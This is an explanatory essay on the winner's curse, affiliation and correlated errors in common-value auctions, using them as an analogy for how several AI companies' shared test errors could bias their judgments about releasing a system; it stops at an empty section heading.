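# Correlated signals in common-value auctions as a model of AI developers' risk judgments

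## Common-value auctions and the winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value at the time of bidding, so each bidder has to rely on an estimate. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, so a winner who trusts it tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. They developed the theory largely with oil leases in mind, but the same conditions arise elsewhere, when people separately estimate the same unknown quantity and the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. AI development may be such a case, since several companies each have to estimate how dangerous a system would be before they choose whether to build or release it.

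### Private and common values

Auction theory began with private values rather than common ones. In the early 1960s the economist William Vickrey analysed auctions in which each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them and would not revise that value on learning what others would pay. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' lay guide to the work that won Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson the Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. How much one bidder would enjoy the dinner does not depend on how much another would.

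The value of a lease to drill for oil under the seabed depends on how much oil is there, how easily a company can extract it and what price it will fetch. Most of this is the same whichever company holds the lease, so Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, treat the value of such rights as equal for all bidders, to a first approximation, while the bidders' estimates differ. They report that US oil companies paid $2.8 billion for 147 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico on one day in September 1980. A company that values a tract at $60 million, and then learns that four rivals' geologists value it near $20 million, has good reason to reconsider, because the rivals were estimating the value of the same oil.

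Most real sales mix common and private value. A company bidding for natural gas cares about the size of the reservoir, which is the same for all bidders, and about its own extraction cost, which depends on its technology. The pure common-value case leaves out these differences between bidders to isolate the effect of uncertainty.

Let V be the common value and X one bidder's private estimate of it, which economists call a signal. In the simplest model, X = V + e, where e is the bidder's error. This error is zero on average and independent of the other bidders' errors.

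### Auction formats and equilibrium

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price sealed-bid auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction, bidding is open and the price rises until only one bidder is still willing to pay it. Milgrom and Weber study a version in which every bidder can see how many rivals are still active.

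Under the second-price rule with private values, your best bid is exactly what the prize is worth to you, whatever the others do. Suppose that is $100. Bidding $120 instead changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then you win but pay more than the prize is worth to you. Bidding $80 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then you lose a prize you could have bought for less than it is worth to you.

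A first-price auction has no such shortcut, because the best bid depends on how the others bid. Economists look for an equilibrium, a rule for turning estimates into bids that no bidder gains by abandoning if the others follow it. *Auction Theory* (Levin, 2004), a set of lecture notes, derives the rule for private values, in which each bidder bids the expected highest rival value, assuming that every rival value is below their own.

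With five bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100 million, each bidder bids four-fifths of its value. A bidder with a value of $50 million bids $40 million and wins one time in sixteen, when all four rivals have values below $50 million. The profit on winning is $10 million, so the average profit is about $0.63 million. Raising the bid to $45 million wins more often but lowers the average profit to $0.50 million, and cutting it to $30 million lowers the average to $0.40 million. No bidder has misjudged anything. They bid below their values only because a winner who pays its full value earns nothing.

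### Why the winner overestimates

Uncertainty about the value adds a second reason for caution. Suppose five companies bid for a lease that is worth $100 million to any of them. Each company estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $20 million and averages zero over many leases.

The highest of the five estimates is too high unless all five fall below the truth. Each falls below it with probability one half, so all five do with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The highest estimate is therefore too high in 97% of sales, as the open textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* points out. We can see by how much if we imagine running the sale many times, sorting the five estimates from highest to lowest each time, and averaging each rank separately.

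| Rank of estimate | Average error (standard deviations) | Average estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | +1.16 | 123.3 |
| Second | +0.50 | 109.9 |
| Third | 0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | −0.50 | 90.1 |
| Lowest | −1.16 | 76.7 |

The five rows still average $100 million. The bias comes from selection. A company's estimates are right on average across all the leases it looks at, but they average 1.16 standard deviations too high on the leases where its estimate is the highest.

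If the companies bid their estimates, the winner of a first-price auction pays $123.3 million on average and loses $23.3 million. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the second-highest estimate but still loses $9.9 million on average.

The winner's overestimate grows with the number of bidders, quickly at first and then slowly. The textbook chapter gives it as 0.56 standard deviations for two bidders, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The overestimate is also proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates, so the winner's curse is worst when estimates are least reliable.

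*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse. In one, the winning bid exceeds the value of the prize, so the winner loses money. In the milder version, the prize is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. Bidders who reason correctly expect the winning estimate to be too high, so they can avoid the loss and will not be disappointed. The highest estimate is still too high, however anyone bids. The term "winner's curse" is most useful as a name for this overestimate, which leads to both the loss and the disappointment when bidders fail to allow for it.

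### Valuing the prize as if one had won

A company cannot see its rivals' estimates before a sealed-bid sale, but it can work out what winning would imply about them: none was higher than its own. Levin calls winning "bad news" for this reason. Before bidding, a careful company therefore considers what the lease would be worth given both its own estimate and the assumption that no rival's was higher.

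Suppose a company estimates a tract's value at $130 million and knows nothing else about it. For each possible true value V, the company considers how likely it is that its own error was 130 − V and that all four rivals had lower errors. If z is the company's error in standard deviations, (130 − V)/20, this joint likelihood is proportional to φ(z)Φ(z)⁴, where φ is the height of the normal curve at z and Φ is the probability that a single rival's error is below z. Apart from a constant, this is the distribution of the largest of five independent errors, and its average is the 1.16 in the table. Given that the company has won, the lease is therefore worth $130 million less $23.3 million, or $106.7 million.

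Bidding below one's own estimate is called bid shading. The company first lowers its estimate to $106.7 million to correct for the winner's curse, and in a first-price auction it then bids below that to leave itself a profit. If all five companies make the same correction, the one with the highest estimate still wins, but the correction keeps it from paying for its own error.

The simple subtraction works only if the company knows nothing else about the tract's value. A company that knew from experience that tracts in the area are seldom worth more than $90 million would distrust an estimate of $130 million even if it had no rivals.

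In an English auction, bidders get some of the missing information during the bidding. *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson's Nobel lecture (2021), describes a bidder who starts with an unbiased estimate, gradually learns that it is extreme as the others drop out, and lowers the price at which to quit.

### From oil leases to a general theory

Oil companies experienced the winner's curse before economists had a theory of it. Ed Capen, an engineer at Atlantic Refining (later Atlantic Richfield), described this in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. In the early 1960s the company won virtually everything it bid on at one Gulf of Mexico sale and was then short of money for a couple of years. At another sale soon after, the geologists, the geophysicists and the research staff each cut their figures without knowing the others were doing the same, and the company bought nothing. Capen's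 colleagues Bill Campbell and Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding in 20,000 random trials, and from 1967 the company based its offshore bids on the method.

The recommended bid was about 30% of estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty. This is a much larger reduction than in the example above, but oil estimates also varied far more. Thaler reports from the engineers' data that the highest serious bid on a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

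Capen, Clapp and Campbell coined the term "winner's curse" in their 1971 paper "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations". They claimed that since 1950 the industry had earned less in the Gulf than it would have at a local credit union, and they blamed auctions' tendency to select overestimates. They wrote that a company that beats two or three rivals to a tract may feel fine, but one that beats fifty should feel "ill". The selection argument is mathematically sound, and "On Competitive Bidding", which presented a formal model in *Operations Research* in 1975, confirmed it under more general conditions. It is less clear whether the argument explains the oil companies' returns, since later studies of the same leases disagree about how poor those returns were, and economists have long argued over how much real bidders suffer from the curse.

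A case study of offshore leases had led Wilson to publish an equilibrium analysis of the same problem in 1969, two years before the engineers named the effect. The bidders in his model know that winning suggests their estimate was too high, so they bid below their best estimates. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, they also bid more cautiously as uncertainty grows.

His 1977 paper is about what happens to the price when there are many bidders. Levin's notes give a simple version. The value V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each bidder's signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to V, so no signal is higher than the true value. A bidder who has a signal of 0.5 and ignores the other bidders would expect V to be about 0.72.

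In the equilibrium of a second-price auction with five such bidders, each one bids what the prize would be worth if the highest rival signal equaled its own, because only then would a slightly higher or lower bid change the result. The bidder with the signal of 0.5 therefore bids 0.62. With fifty bidders it is so cautious that it bids 0.51, barely above its floor. The price still ends up close to V, because among fifty bidders somebody's floor will almost certainly lie close to V.

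Wilson proved that the sale price converges on the true value as the number of bidders increases, so the price can be more accurate than any single bidder's estimate. He has since called his argument "awkward", because it relied on the range of possible signals moving with the value, as the floors do here. Other economists later obtained convergence on weaker assumptions. The result still depends heavily on the bidders' errors being independent, because bidders can correct one another only if they are wrong for different reasons.

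Milgrom and Weber's 1982 paper combined private values, common values and mixtures of the two in a single model. The model allows bidders' estimates to be statistically dependent through a condition called affiliation, which roughly means that a high value of one estimate makes high values of the others relatively more likely. When estimates are dependent, the auction format affects the price. On average, the English auction brings the seller at least as much as the second-price auction, which brings at least as much as the first-price auction. The seller can also raise the expected price by adopting a policy of publishing expert appraisals of the item. The model is relevant here because it allows bidders' errors to be related.

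### The question for AI developers

Suppose that several companies could each release a powerful AI system, and that each has to judge whether the release would do more good than harm. The net value of release, V, is much the same whichever company acts, because the consequences reach everyone. X is one company's estimate of V. The company with the most favourable estimate may well act first, and that estimate will tend to be too favourable even if every company is careful and unbiased. This selection effect does not require an auction. It is closely related to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning parties to take a harmful action too often when any one of them can take it alone.

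The independence assumption looks doubtful. Levin gives the example of bidders for a stand of timber who each sample part of the forest. If the areas they sample overlap, their estimates are unlikely to be independent. AI companies' evidence may overlap in much the same way when they read the same research, rely on the same outside evaluators and test their systems with the same tools. A flaw in a shared test would push all their estimates in the same direction. Each estimate would consist of the true value, an error shared by all the companies and an error specific to that company. The estimates would lie closer together, so the highest would stand out less, but comparing them would not reveal the shared error. Should an AI company in this position correct its estimate by more than an oil company would, or by less?

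Milgrom and Weber wrote about auctions and did not claim that their results apply to AI developers' decisions, so the application to AI is an analogy. An AI developer submits no bid to a seller, one company's release need not prevent another's, and much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people who took no part in the decision. Each assumption of the analogy needs testing against what the companies know and do.

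## What affiliation means, and why agreement can come from truth or from shared error

If two companies survey the same tract and one company's estimate is high, the other's probably is too. The tract may really be rich, or both surveys may contain the same mistake. Affiliation, the condition that Milgrom and Weber place on bidders' estimates, allows for both explanations. Anyone who wants to learn V from the estimates has to know which explanation is right, because agreement is strong evidence about the tract if the surveys are accurate but may be worthless if they share a mistake.

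### The affiliation inequality

Suppose that half of all tracts are rich and half are poor, and that a survey reads either "high" or "low". Each survey is right 80% of the time, and the two companies' surveys go wrong independently. Both surveys read high with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a rich tract and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on a poor one. The average over all tracts is 0.34. The probabilities of the other combinations are calculated the same way.

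| | Second company reads low | Second company reads high |
|---|---|---|
| First company reads low | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| First company reads high | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The readings are affiliated if the product of the two probabilities of agreement is at least as large as the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. Here 0.34 × 0.34 is 0.116 and 0.16 × 0.16 is 0.026, so the readings easily meet this condition. If they were independent, all four probabilities would be 0.25 and the products would be equal, so independent variables also count as affiliated, though they only just meet the condition.

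Milgrom and Weber's definition covers any number of bidders and any number of possible estimates, and it includes V as well. Let z be a list containing one possible value for each variable, and let z' be another such list. The list z∨z' takes the higher of the two entries in each position, and z∧z' takes the lower. If f is the probability of a list (or its probability density, when the variables are continuous), the variables are affiliated when

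f(z∨z') f(z∧z') ≥ f(z) f(z')

for every choice of z and z'. In the table, z could be (high, low) and z' could be (low, high). Then z∨z' is (high, high), z∧z' is (low, low), and the inequality is the comparison of products we have just made.

When the list contains only V and one company's estimate, the inequality is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher an estimate is, the more strongly it favours a high value of V over a low one. For example, if a company's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the tract is worth either $80 million or $120 million, an estimate of $100 million is equally likely in both cases. An estimate of $110 million is 2.7 times as likely if the tract is worth $120 million as if it is worth $80 million, and an estimate of $120 million is 7.4 times as likely.

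A higher estimate is not always stronger evidence of a higher value. If a company's instruments occasionally fail and produce a random figure, an estimate of $500 million probably comes from a failure, so it barely helps distinguish a true value of $80 million from one of $120 million. An estimate of $120 million would be stronger evidence for the higher value.

### Why affiliation is stronger than positive correlation

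Positive correlation means that, on average over the whole range, high values of one variable tend to go with high values of the other, while affiliation has to hold in every part of the range. De Castro and Paarsch (2010) point out in *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* that with two bidders and three possible estimates, the inequality must hold for every pair of rows and every pair of columns in the table of probabilities, which makes nine comparisons. If the bidders are symmetric, some of these are duplicates, but more possible estimates or more bidders add conditions.

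Estimates can be positively correlated without being affiliated. Suppose, for example, that a tract's value depends on the amount and grade of its oil. Both companies know the amount, which is equally likely to make the tract worth $20 million or $30 million. Each company then tests its own sample for grade and has an even chance of a good result, which adds $20 million to its estimate. The estimates have a correlation of 0.2 because the companies agree about the amount.

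A company with an estimate of $30 million must have a large amount and a poor grade result. Its rival also knows that the amount is large, so the rival's estimate is $30 million or $50 million, or $40 million on average. A company with an estimate of $40 million must have a small amount and a good grade result, so its rival's estimate is $20 million or $40 million, or $30 million on average. Over this part of the range, a higher estimate for one company means a lower estimate, on average, for its rival.

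Milgrom and Weber assume affiliation rather than just positive correlation because their analysis depends on bidders with higher estimates making higher bids. Affiliation guarantees, as positive correlation does not, that raising any bidder's estimate while holding the others fixed never lowers the expected value of V.

### How restrictive the condition is

The economist Luciano de Castro objects in *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models* (2009) that the usual argument for affiliation supports only a weaker condition. Economists often introduce affiliation with the intuition that when one estimate is high, others are likely to be high too, but many statistical definitions of positive dependence fit that intuition. De Castro compares seven of them, from positive correlation up to affiliation, and proves that affiliation is the strictest. He finds only one stricter definition in a 1972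 catalogue of more than thirty.

De Castro also proves that affiliated distributions are rare, in that every continuous one has non-affiliated distributions arbitrarily close to it. I don't think rarity alone is a strong objection, because independence is rarer still and economists assume it all the time. De Castro allows that the cases that matter in practice could lie within this small set.

His objection about bidders who combine several kinds of evidence is more serious. In the example above, the companies' information about the amount of oil is affiliated, and so is their information about its grade, but their estimates of the total value are not. De Castro makes the same point with an oil lease whose value depends on the size of the field and the quality of the oil. An AI company judging a release would also combine several estimates, perhaps of what the system can do, how well its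 safeguards work and how people will use it. The companies' overall judgments might not be affiliated even if each of these estimates were.

A related difficulty is that a single number represents everything a bidder knows. Milgrom and Weber acknowledge that this number has to summarise what the bidder knows about its rivals' signals as well as about the prize. A company that bases its estimate on a public test knows that its rivals have probably seen the same test, but the estimate alone does not show this.

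De Castro then asks which of the theory's results hold under weaker conditions. He studies private-value auctions between two risk-neutral bidders whose values are related. Under a condition only slightly weaker than affiliation, the first-price auction still has an equilibrium in which higher values lead to higher bids, and the second-price auction still raises at least as much money on average. If a higher value for one bidder only shifts the whole distribution of the other's value upwards, that equilibrium may not exist and the first-price auction may raise more, even though this condition seems to capture the intuition behind affiliation. De Castro reports that the first-price auction typically raises more than the second-price auction when he considers positively dependent distributions in general.

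The winner's curse does not require the estimates to be affiliated. The highest estimate is never below any one company's estimate, and each company's error averages zero. The average error of the highest estimate therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive unless the companies always have the same estimate. Affiliation matters for the theory of how bidders respond to the curse and which auction format raises more revenue.

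De Castro and Paarsch devised a test of whether bidders' information is affiliated and applied it to sealed bids for road-resurfacing contracts in Michigan, treating each company's cost as private. They did not reject affiliation, and the dependence they estimated was strong. Failing to reject affiliation does not establish it, and road contractors' costs are very different from estimates of a common value, but the result is at least a reason not to dismiss the assumption as a mathematical convenience.

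### Affiliated estimates with independent errors

Estimates can be affiliated without sharing errors. In the table of survey readings, the two surveys' errors were independent, but their readings were affiliated because both depended on whether the tract was rich.

The same is true of the standard common-value model, which Milgrom and Weber call the mineral rights model. Each bidder's estimate depends on V, and the estimates are independent once V is fixed. Milgrom and Weber show that V and the estimates are then affiliated if each estimate has the monotone likelihood ratio property. De Castro notes that when an estimate is V plus an independent error, this property means that the logarithm of the error's density is concave, which rules out the fat tails produced by occasional instrument failures. Normal errors satisfy this condition. In a 1989 passage that de Castro quotes, Milgrom observed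 that bidders who estimate the same quantities will have correlated estimates even if their errors are independent.

Shared error can produce the same table. Suppose half of all tracts lie under a layer of salt, which is unrelated to whether they contain oil, and the surveys respond only to the salt. Each survey reads high 80% of the time where there is salt and 20% where there is none. The probability that both read high is again 0.34, and the probabilities of the other combinations are also unchanged. Two high readings raise the probability that the tract is rich from 50% to 94% if the surveys respond to oil, but leave it at 50% if they respond to salt.

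Milgrom and Weber's "generalized mineral rights model" keeps a single value V for all bidders but does not require their estimates to be independent once V is fixed. They also note that affiliation allows for versions of the mineral rights model in which the bidders' errors are positively correlated.

### A model with shared error

To see how much shared error matters, we can split each company's error into two parts. A company's estimate is

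X = V + C + e

where C is the shared error, the same for every company, and e is the company's own error. V is normal with mean m and variance τ², so m is what one would expect the prize to be worth before seeing any estimate. The total error of one estimate has variance σ², and ρ is the fraction of this variance that is shared. C therefore has variance ρσ² and e has variance (1−ρ)σ². Both are normal and average zero, and V, C and the companies' own errors are all independent of one another.

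With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary mineral rights model. With ρ = 1, every company has the same estimate. For any ρ below 1, V and the estimates satisfy the affiliation inequality.

Economists often model correlated signals by giving each one a common part and an individual part, and the common part can be a fact or an error. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) models auctions on the Ethereum blockchain in which traders compete for opportunities to profit from the order of transactions. Each trader's valuation contains a common factor and an individual one, weighted to give any two traders' underlying signals a chosen correlation. The common factor is a real feature of the opportunity, such as a price gap between two exchanges, and each trader knows what the opportunity is worth to it. The correlation would look the same if the common factor were instead a fault in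 a price feed that all the traders used.

If a very large number of companies averaged their estimates, their individual errors would cancel out, but the shared error would not. The average would converge on the pooled estimate, W = V + C.

Each company's estimate is W plus its own error, so the estimates tell us about V only through what they tell us about W. Suppose for a moment that we know W exactly. It may differ from m because the prize is unusual, because the shared error is large, or both. V contributes τ² to the variance of W, and C contributes ρσ². On average, the fraction of the gap between W and m that comes from V is therefore

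β = τ² / (τ² + ρσ²)

and the best estimate of V is m + β(W − m). In reality we have only the companies' estimates, so we replace W by its expected value given all of them, written E[W]. Because the formula is linear in W, the replacement is exact:

best estimate of V = m + β(E[W] − m)

With no shared error, β is 1 and the best estimate of V equals the best estimate of W. As the shared error grows, β falls and the best estimate of V stays closer to m, whatever the companies believe.

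Suppose that tracts in an area are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and that the companies' errors also have a standard deviation of $20 million. Five companies' estimates of one tract average $130 million. If their errors are independent, the best estimate of the tract's value, V, is $125 million. If half of the error variance is shared, E[W] is $128.1 million and β is two-thirds, so the best estimate of V is $118.8 million.

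Adding more companies helps less when they share errors. If an unlimited number of estimates averaged $130 million and their errors were independent, the errors would cancel and we would know that the tract was worth $130 million. If half of the error variance were shared, the best estimate from the same average would be $120 million, with a standard deviation of $11.5 million.

### The same estimates from different causes

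To calculate β, we need to know how much of the variation in W comes from V and how much from C. We cannot determine this from the estimates. The table below compares two sets of companies. In one, the true values vary widely and the companies estimate them accurately. In the other, the true values vary little and most of the variation in the estimates comes from a shared error.

| | Accurate companies | Companies with a shared error |
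|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true value (τ²) | 9 | 1 |
| Total error variance (σ²) | 1 | 9 |
| Fraction of error variance shared (ρ) | 0 | 8/9 |
| Variance of the shared error (ρσ²) | 0 | 8 |
| Variance of a company's own error | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of each estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two companies' estimates | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| β | 1 | 1/9 |

If m is the same in both columns, the estimates have the same mean, variance and correlation. These fully determine a joint normal distribution, for any number of companies. Each pattern of estimates is therefore as likely in one column as in the other, so no statistical test on the estimates could distinguish the two.

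The correct conclusions about V are very different in the two cases. Suppose many companies' estimates average 3 points above m. If the companies are accurate, V is 3 points above m. If they have the shared error, the best estimate of V is only a third of a point above m. The companies have then learned almost nothing despite agreeing closely, because their estimates reduce the standard deviation of V only from 1 to 0.94.

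A single decision reveals even less than a long series. When several companies estimate the same V, their estimates differ only because of their individual errors, which have a variance of 1 in both columns. Close agreement shows that the individual errors are small, but the shared error could be any size.

A record of past cases in which V later became known could show whether companies agree because they are accurate or because they share an error. If we plotted the true values against the average of many companies' estimates, the slope would be close to 1 for the accurate companies and close to 1/9 for the companies with the shared error. Oil companies can build such a record by drilling, although only on tracts that somebody bought. An AI company would have a harder time, because it may observe some consequences of the systems it released but will seldom find out what would have happened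 if it had released the ones it held back.

An outside signal can replace known outcomes in estimating β. Suppose an independent evaluator estimates V with an error unrelated to C. Over many cases, the covariance between the evaluator's estimate and each company's estimate would be 9 for the accurate companies and 1 for the companies with the shared error. The covariance between two companies' estimates is 9 in both sets. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives β.

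The method fails if the evaluator has the same shared error as the companies. The covariance would then be 9 for both sets, and the calculation would give β = 1 even for companies whose agreement was mostly error. The estimates cannot establish whether an evaluator's errors are unrelated to the companies' errors. That depends on where the evaluator's evidence comes from.

Econometricians face a similar problem when they study bids. De Castro and Paarsch describe a 1996 result by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong, who showed that any model in which bidders' values are affiliated is observationally equivalent to one in which those values are private. A researcher who sees only the bids therefore cannot tell whether the bidders were estimating the same unknown quantity or had related tastes or costs.

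### Shared ways of reading evidence

In the working model, the shared error is a number added to every estimate. A distinction in *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) can help explain where such an error might come from. A generated signal is a distorted measurement of the outcome, like a reading from an imperfect instrument. An interpreted signal is a prediction that someone makes from the features of the situation they happen to observe. Hong and Page argue that independent errors are a reasonable starting assumption for generated signals but unlikely for interpreted ones.

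Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, use causal diagrams to distinguish generated signals from interpreted ones. For generated signals, V causes each signal, and nothing else connects the signals. Once V is fixed, one signal carries no further information about another. For interpreted signals, the features of the situation determine both V and what each observer predicts. The features can still vary when V is fixed, so the predictions can still be related.

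They give the example of predicting a car's value from its age, mileage, type and condition. Suppose two appraisers consider exactly these features, and neither checks whether the car has been in a flood. Both will overvalue a flood-damaged car by about the same amount. Their errors are related because they left out the same feature, even though neither copied the other and both may have inspected the car carefully.

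Independent errors are very hard to achieve with interpreted signals. Wellman and colleagues describe a result of Hong and Page's for signals with two possible values. Such signals are independent given the outcome only if the outcome depends on the features in essentially one particular way. Each observer must also see every feature but one, and each must miss a different one. Wellman and colleagues call this case very unrealistic.

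Observers who look at different features can have errors that offset one another. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, the prize is worth 1 if either of two features is present and 0 if neither is. The prize could be a tract with two layers of rock, either of which might hold oil. Two companies each survey a different layer, and each layer has an even chance of holding oil, independently of the other. The two survey results are independent, but once we know that the tract is worth 1, they become negatively related, because if one company found nothing, the other must have found oil.

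This example violates affiliation, because two empty layers cannot occur in a tract worth 1. The winner's curse still occurs. A company that finds nothing in its own layer values the tract at 1/2, because the other layer may hold oil. If companies that find oil bid more, a company that finds nothing can win only when its rival also finds nothing, in which case the tract is worthless.

How companies divide the evidence can therefore raise or lower the correlation between their errors. AI companies that rely on the same tests are like the two appraisers, and they could reach the same wrong conclusion without exchanging estimates.

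The working model does not fit interpreted signals perfectly. Appraisers who know they have not checked for flood damage can allow for its average effect on the value of similar cars. Their shared prediction is then already the best one available from the features they observed, and moving it further towards m would be a mistake. X is better understood as a raw reading, before any such allowance, which fits companies that do not know what their tests miss, or know but have not yet corrected for it.

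Even companies that have made the right allowance remain uncertain about the feature they did not observe, and adding more companies that run the same tests does not reduce this uncertainty. One evaluator who examined that feature could reduce the uncertainty more than any number of companies that had not.

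## How correlated errors change the size of the winner's curse

When companies share part of their error, the winner's curse is milder on average, because their estimates lie closer together and the highest one exceeds the truth by less. But the curse is worse in other respects, because the winner's error is harder to predict and it is more likely that every company has overestimated the prize.

The size of the winner's curse could mean the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value, the excess that remains after each company has allowed for the unreliability of its own estimate, or how widely the winner's error varies from one sale to the next. These three quantities do not all move in the same direction as errors become more correlated, so the effect of correlation depends on which one we measure. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best option in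 a randomized experiment, similarly shows that the best correction for the winner's curse depends on which of three goals the decision-maker has.

### The average excess of the highest estimate

In the working model, X = V + C + e, the true value V and the shared error C are the same for every company on a given tract, so they do not affect how the companies' estimates rank. The company with the highest estimate therefore has the highest own error, e, and it overestimates the tract's value by C plus that error. C averages zero over many sales, so the average overestimate equals the average of the highest own error.

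Own errors have a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the total error and ρ is the shared fraction of its variance. Let μ(n) be the average of the highest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

average excess = σ√(1−ρ) × μ(n)

With five companies and a σ of $20 million, the average excess is $23.3 million when errors are independent, $16.4 million when half of the error variance is shared, and $10.4 million when four-fifths is shared. When all of it is shared, the companies have identical estimates and the average excess is zero.

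The statistics behind this formula appear in Owen and Steck's *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1962), which shows how to obtain the means and variances of ranked normal variables with any common correlation from those of independent ones.

The excess falls slowly at first because of the square root. Sharing half of the error variance removes only 29% of the excess, and halving the excess requires sharing three-quarters of the variance.

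Only the companies' individual errors affect which one wins. If a fault in a shared survey adds $15 million to every estimate, the same company still wins. Each company's chance of winning is one in five whatever the shared error is, so winning is not in itself evidence that the shared error is large.

### Allowing for one's own uncertainty

A company that knows its estimates are unreliable will adjust them even if it never thinks about its rivals. Suppose again that tracts in the area are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation (τ) of $20 million, the same as that of the estimation error. Half of the variance of an estimate then comes from real differences between tracts and half from error, so the company should move its estimate halfway towards $100 million. In general, it should keep a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the gap between its estimate and the average. This fraction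 does not depend on ρ, because sharing an error with rivals does not change how accurate the company's own estimate is.

With independent errors, the highest of the five estimates averages $123.3 million, and moving it halfway to $100 million gives $111.6 million. The tracts are still worth $100 million on average, because every tract has a highest estimate and the average includes them all. The adjusted estimate is therefore still $11.6 million too high on average. This excess falls to $8.2 million at ρ = 0.5, $5.2 million at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1.

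The adjustment halves the excess but cannot remove it, because it is right for a company chosen at random and ignores what winning implies about the rivals' estimates. The winner has nothing further to allow for only when all the estimates are identical, since the rivals then have no information that the winner lacks.

### The spread of the winner's error

The winner's total error is C plus the highest own error. These are independent, so their variances add. The highest of five draws varies less than a single draw does, with a variance of 0.448 rather than 1, so the variance of the winner's error is

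ρσ² + 0.448(1−ρ)σ²

which rises as ρ rises. The table gives this spread as a standard deviation alongside the other quantities. All the amounts are in units of σ, and the third column assumes τ = σ.

| Fraction of error variance shared (ρ) | Average excess of the highest estimate | Excess after allowing for one's own uncertainty | Standard deviation of the winner's error | Chance that all five estimates are too high |
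|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

Overall, the highest estimate is closer to the truth when errors are shared. Its mean squared error, which combines the average excess with the spread, falls from 1.80σ² at ρ = 0 to 1.40σ² at ρ = 0.5 and σ² at ρ = 1. A company that bid its raw estimate would be better off if its rivals shared its error.

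A company that corrects for the average excess is worse off when errors are correlated than when they are independent. At ρ = 0, the average excess accounts for 75% of the mean squared error, and the company can remove this part by subtracting 1.16σ. The share falls to 48% at ρ = 0.5 and 23% at ρ = 0.8, and the company cannot predict the rest of the error. If the winner subtracts exactly the average excess for the given ρ, the chance that its corrected estimate is still more than $40 million too high is about 0.4% with independent errors and 2.3% when all the error is shared.

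### When every company is too optimistic

With independent errors, all five estimates are too high in only one sale out of 32, so in nearly every sale at least one company's estimate is at or below the truth. At ρ = 0.5, all five are too high in one sale out of six. At that correlation, the shared error C and each company's own error have the same variance, so −C and the five own errors are six independent draws from the same distribution. All five estimates are too high exactly when −C is the lowest of the six, and each draw is equally likely to be the lowest.

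Two years before Milgrom and Weber's paper, Winkler and Brooks (1980), in *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates*, studied how the winner's curse and optimal bidding strategies change when one bidder's error may depend on another's. They define the curse as the tendency for the highest bidder to have overvalued the item, so it concerns how often the winner is too optimistic rather than by how much.

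We can apply their definition to the five companies. The highest estimate is too high unless all five are too low, so it is too high in 97% of sales at ρ = 0, 83% at ρ = 0.5 and 71% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 1 it is too high in 50% of sales, so there is no winner's curse, because any single unbiased estimate with symmetric errors is too high half the time.

As ρ rises, the winner is less often too optimistic, but when it is, the losers are more likely to be too optimistic as well. At ρ = 0, all five companies overestimate in about 3% of the sales where the winner does. This share rises to 20% at ρ = 0.5 and 100% at ρ = 1. The losers of an auction pay nothing, so this matters little to them, but it matters more if several AI companies each consider releasing a dangerous system, because the companies that hold back at first may be nearly as mistaken as the one that goes ahead.

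### Replacing own error or adding to it

The table holds the total error constant, so a higher ρ means that shared error has replaced own error. This happens when companies stop commissioning their own surveys and all buy the same one, which is no more accurate than those it replaced. The excess shrinks because it comes from selecting among companies with different errors, and those differences are now smaller.

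Shared error can also add to each bidder's own error. Suppose five companies survey a tract separately, and their own errors have a standard deviation of $20 million. The price of oil then becomes uncertain, and all five rely on one price forecast, whose error adds a shared component with a standard deviation of $20 million. Each company's total error now has a standard deviation of $28.3 million, and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives an average excess of $23.3 million, the same as before the price became uncertain, but the standard deviation of the winner's error has risen from $13.4 million to $24.1 million.

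A higher correlation is therefore not evidence that the winner's curse has shrunk. To tell whether it has, we need to know whether the companies' own errors have become smaller.

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* explains that greater uncertainty about the item's value and a larger number of bidders both make the winner's curse more frequent and more severe, because they widen the range of estimates. The claim about uncertainty, which is a common one, holds when greater uncertainty makes bidders' own errors larger. But uncertainty that affects every estimate equally, like the error in the price forecast, doesn't widen the range or add to the average excess.

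### The effect of more bidders

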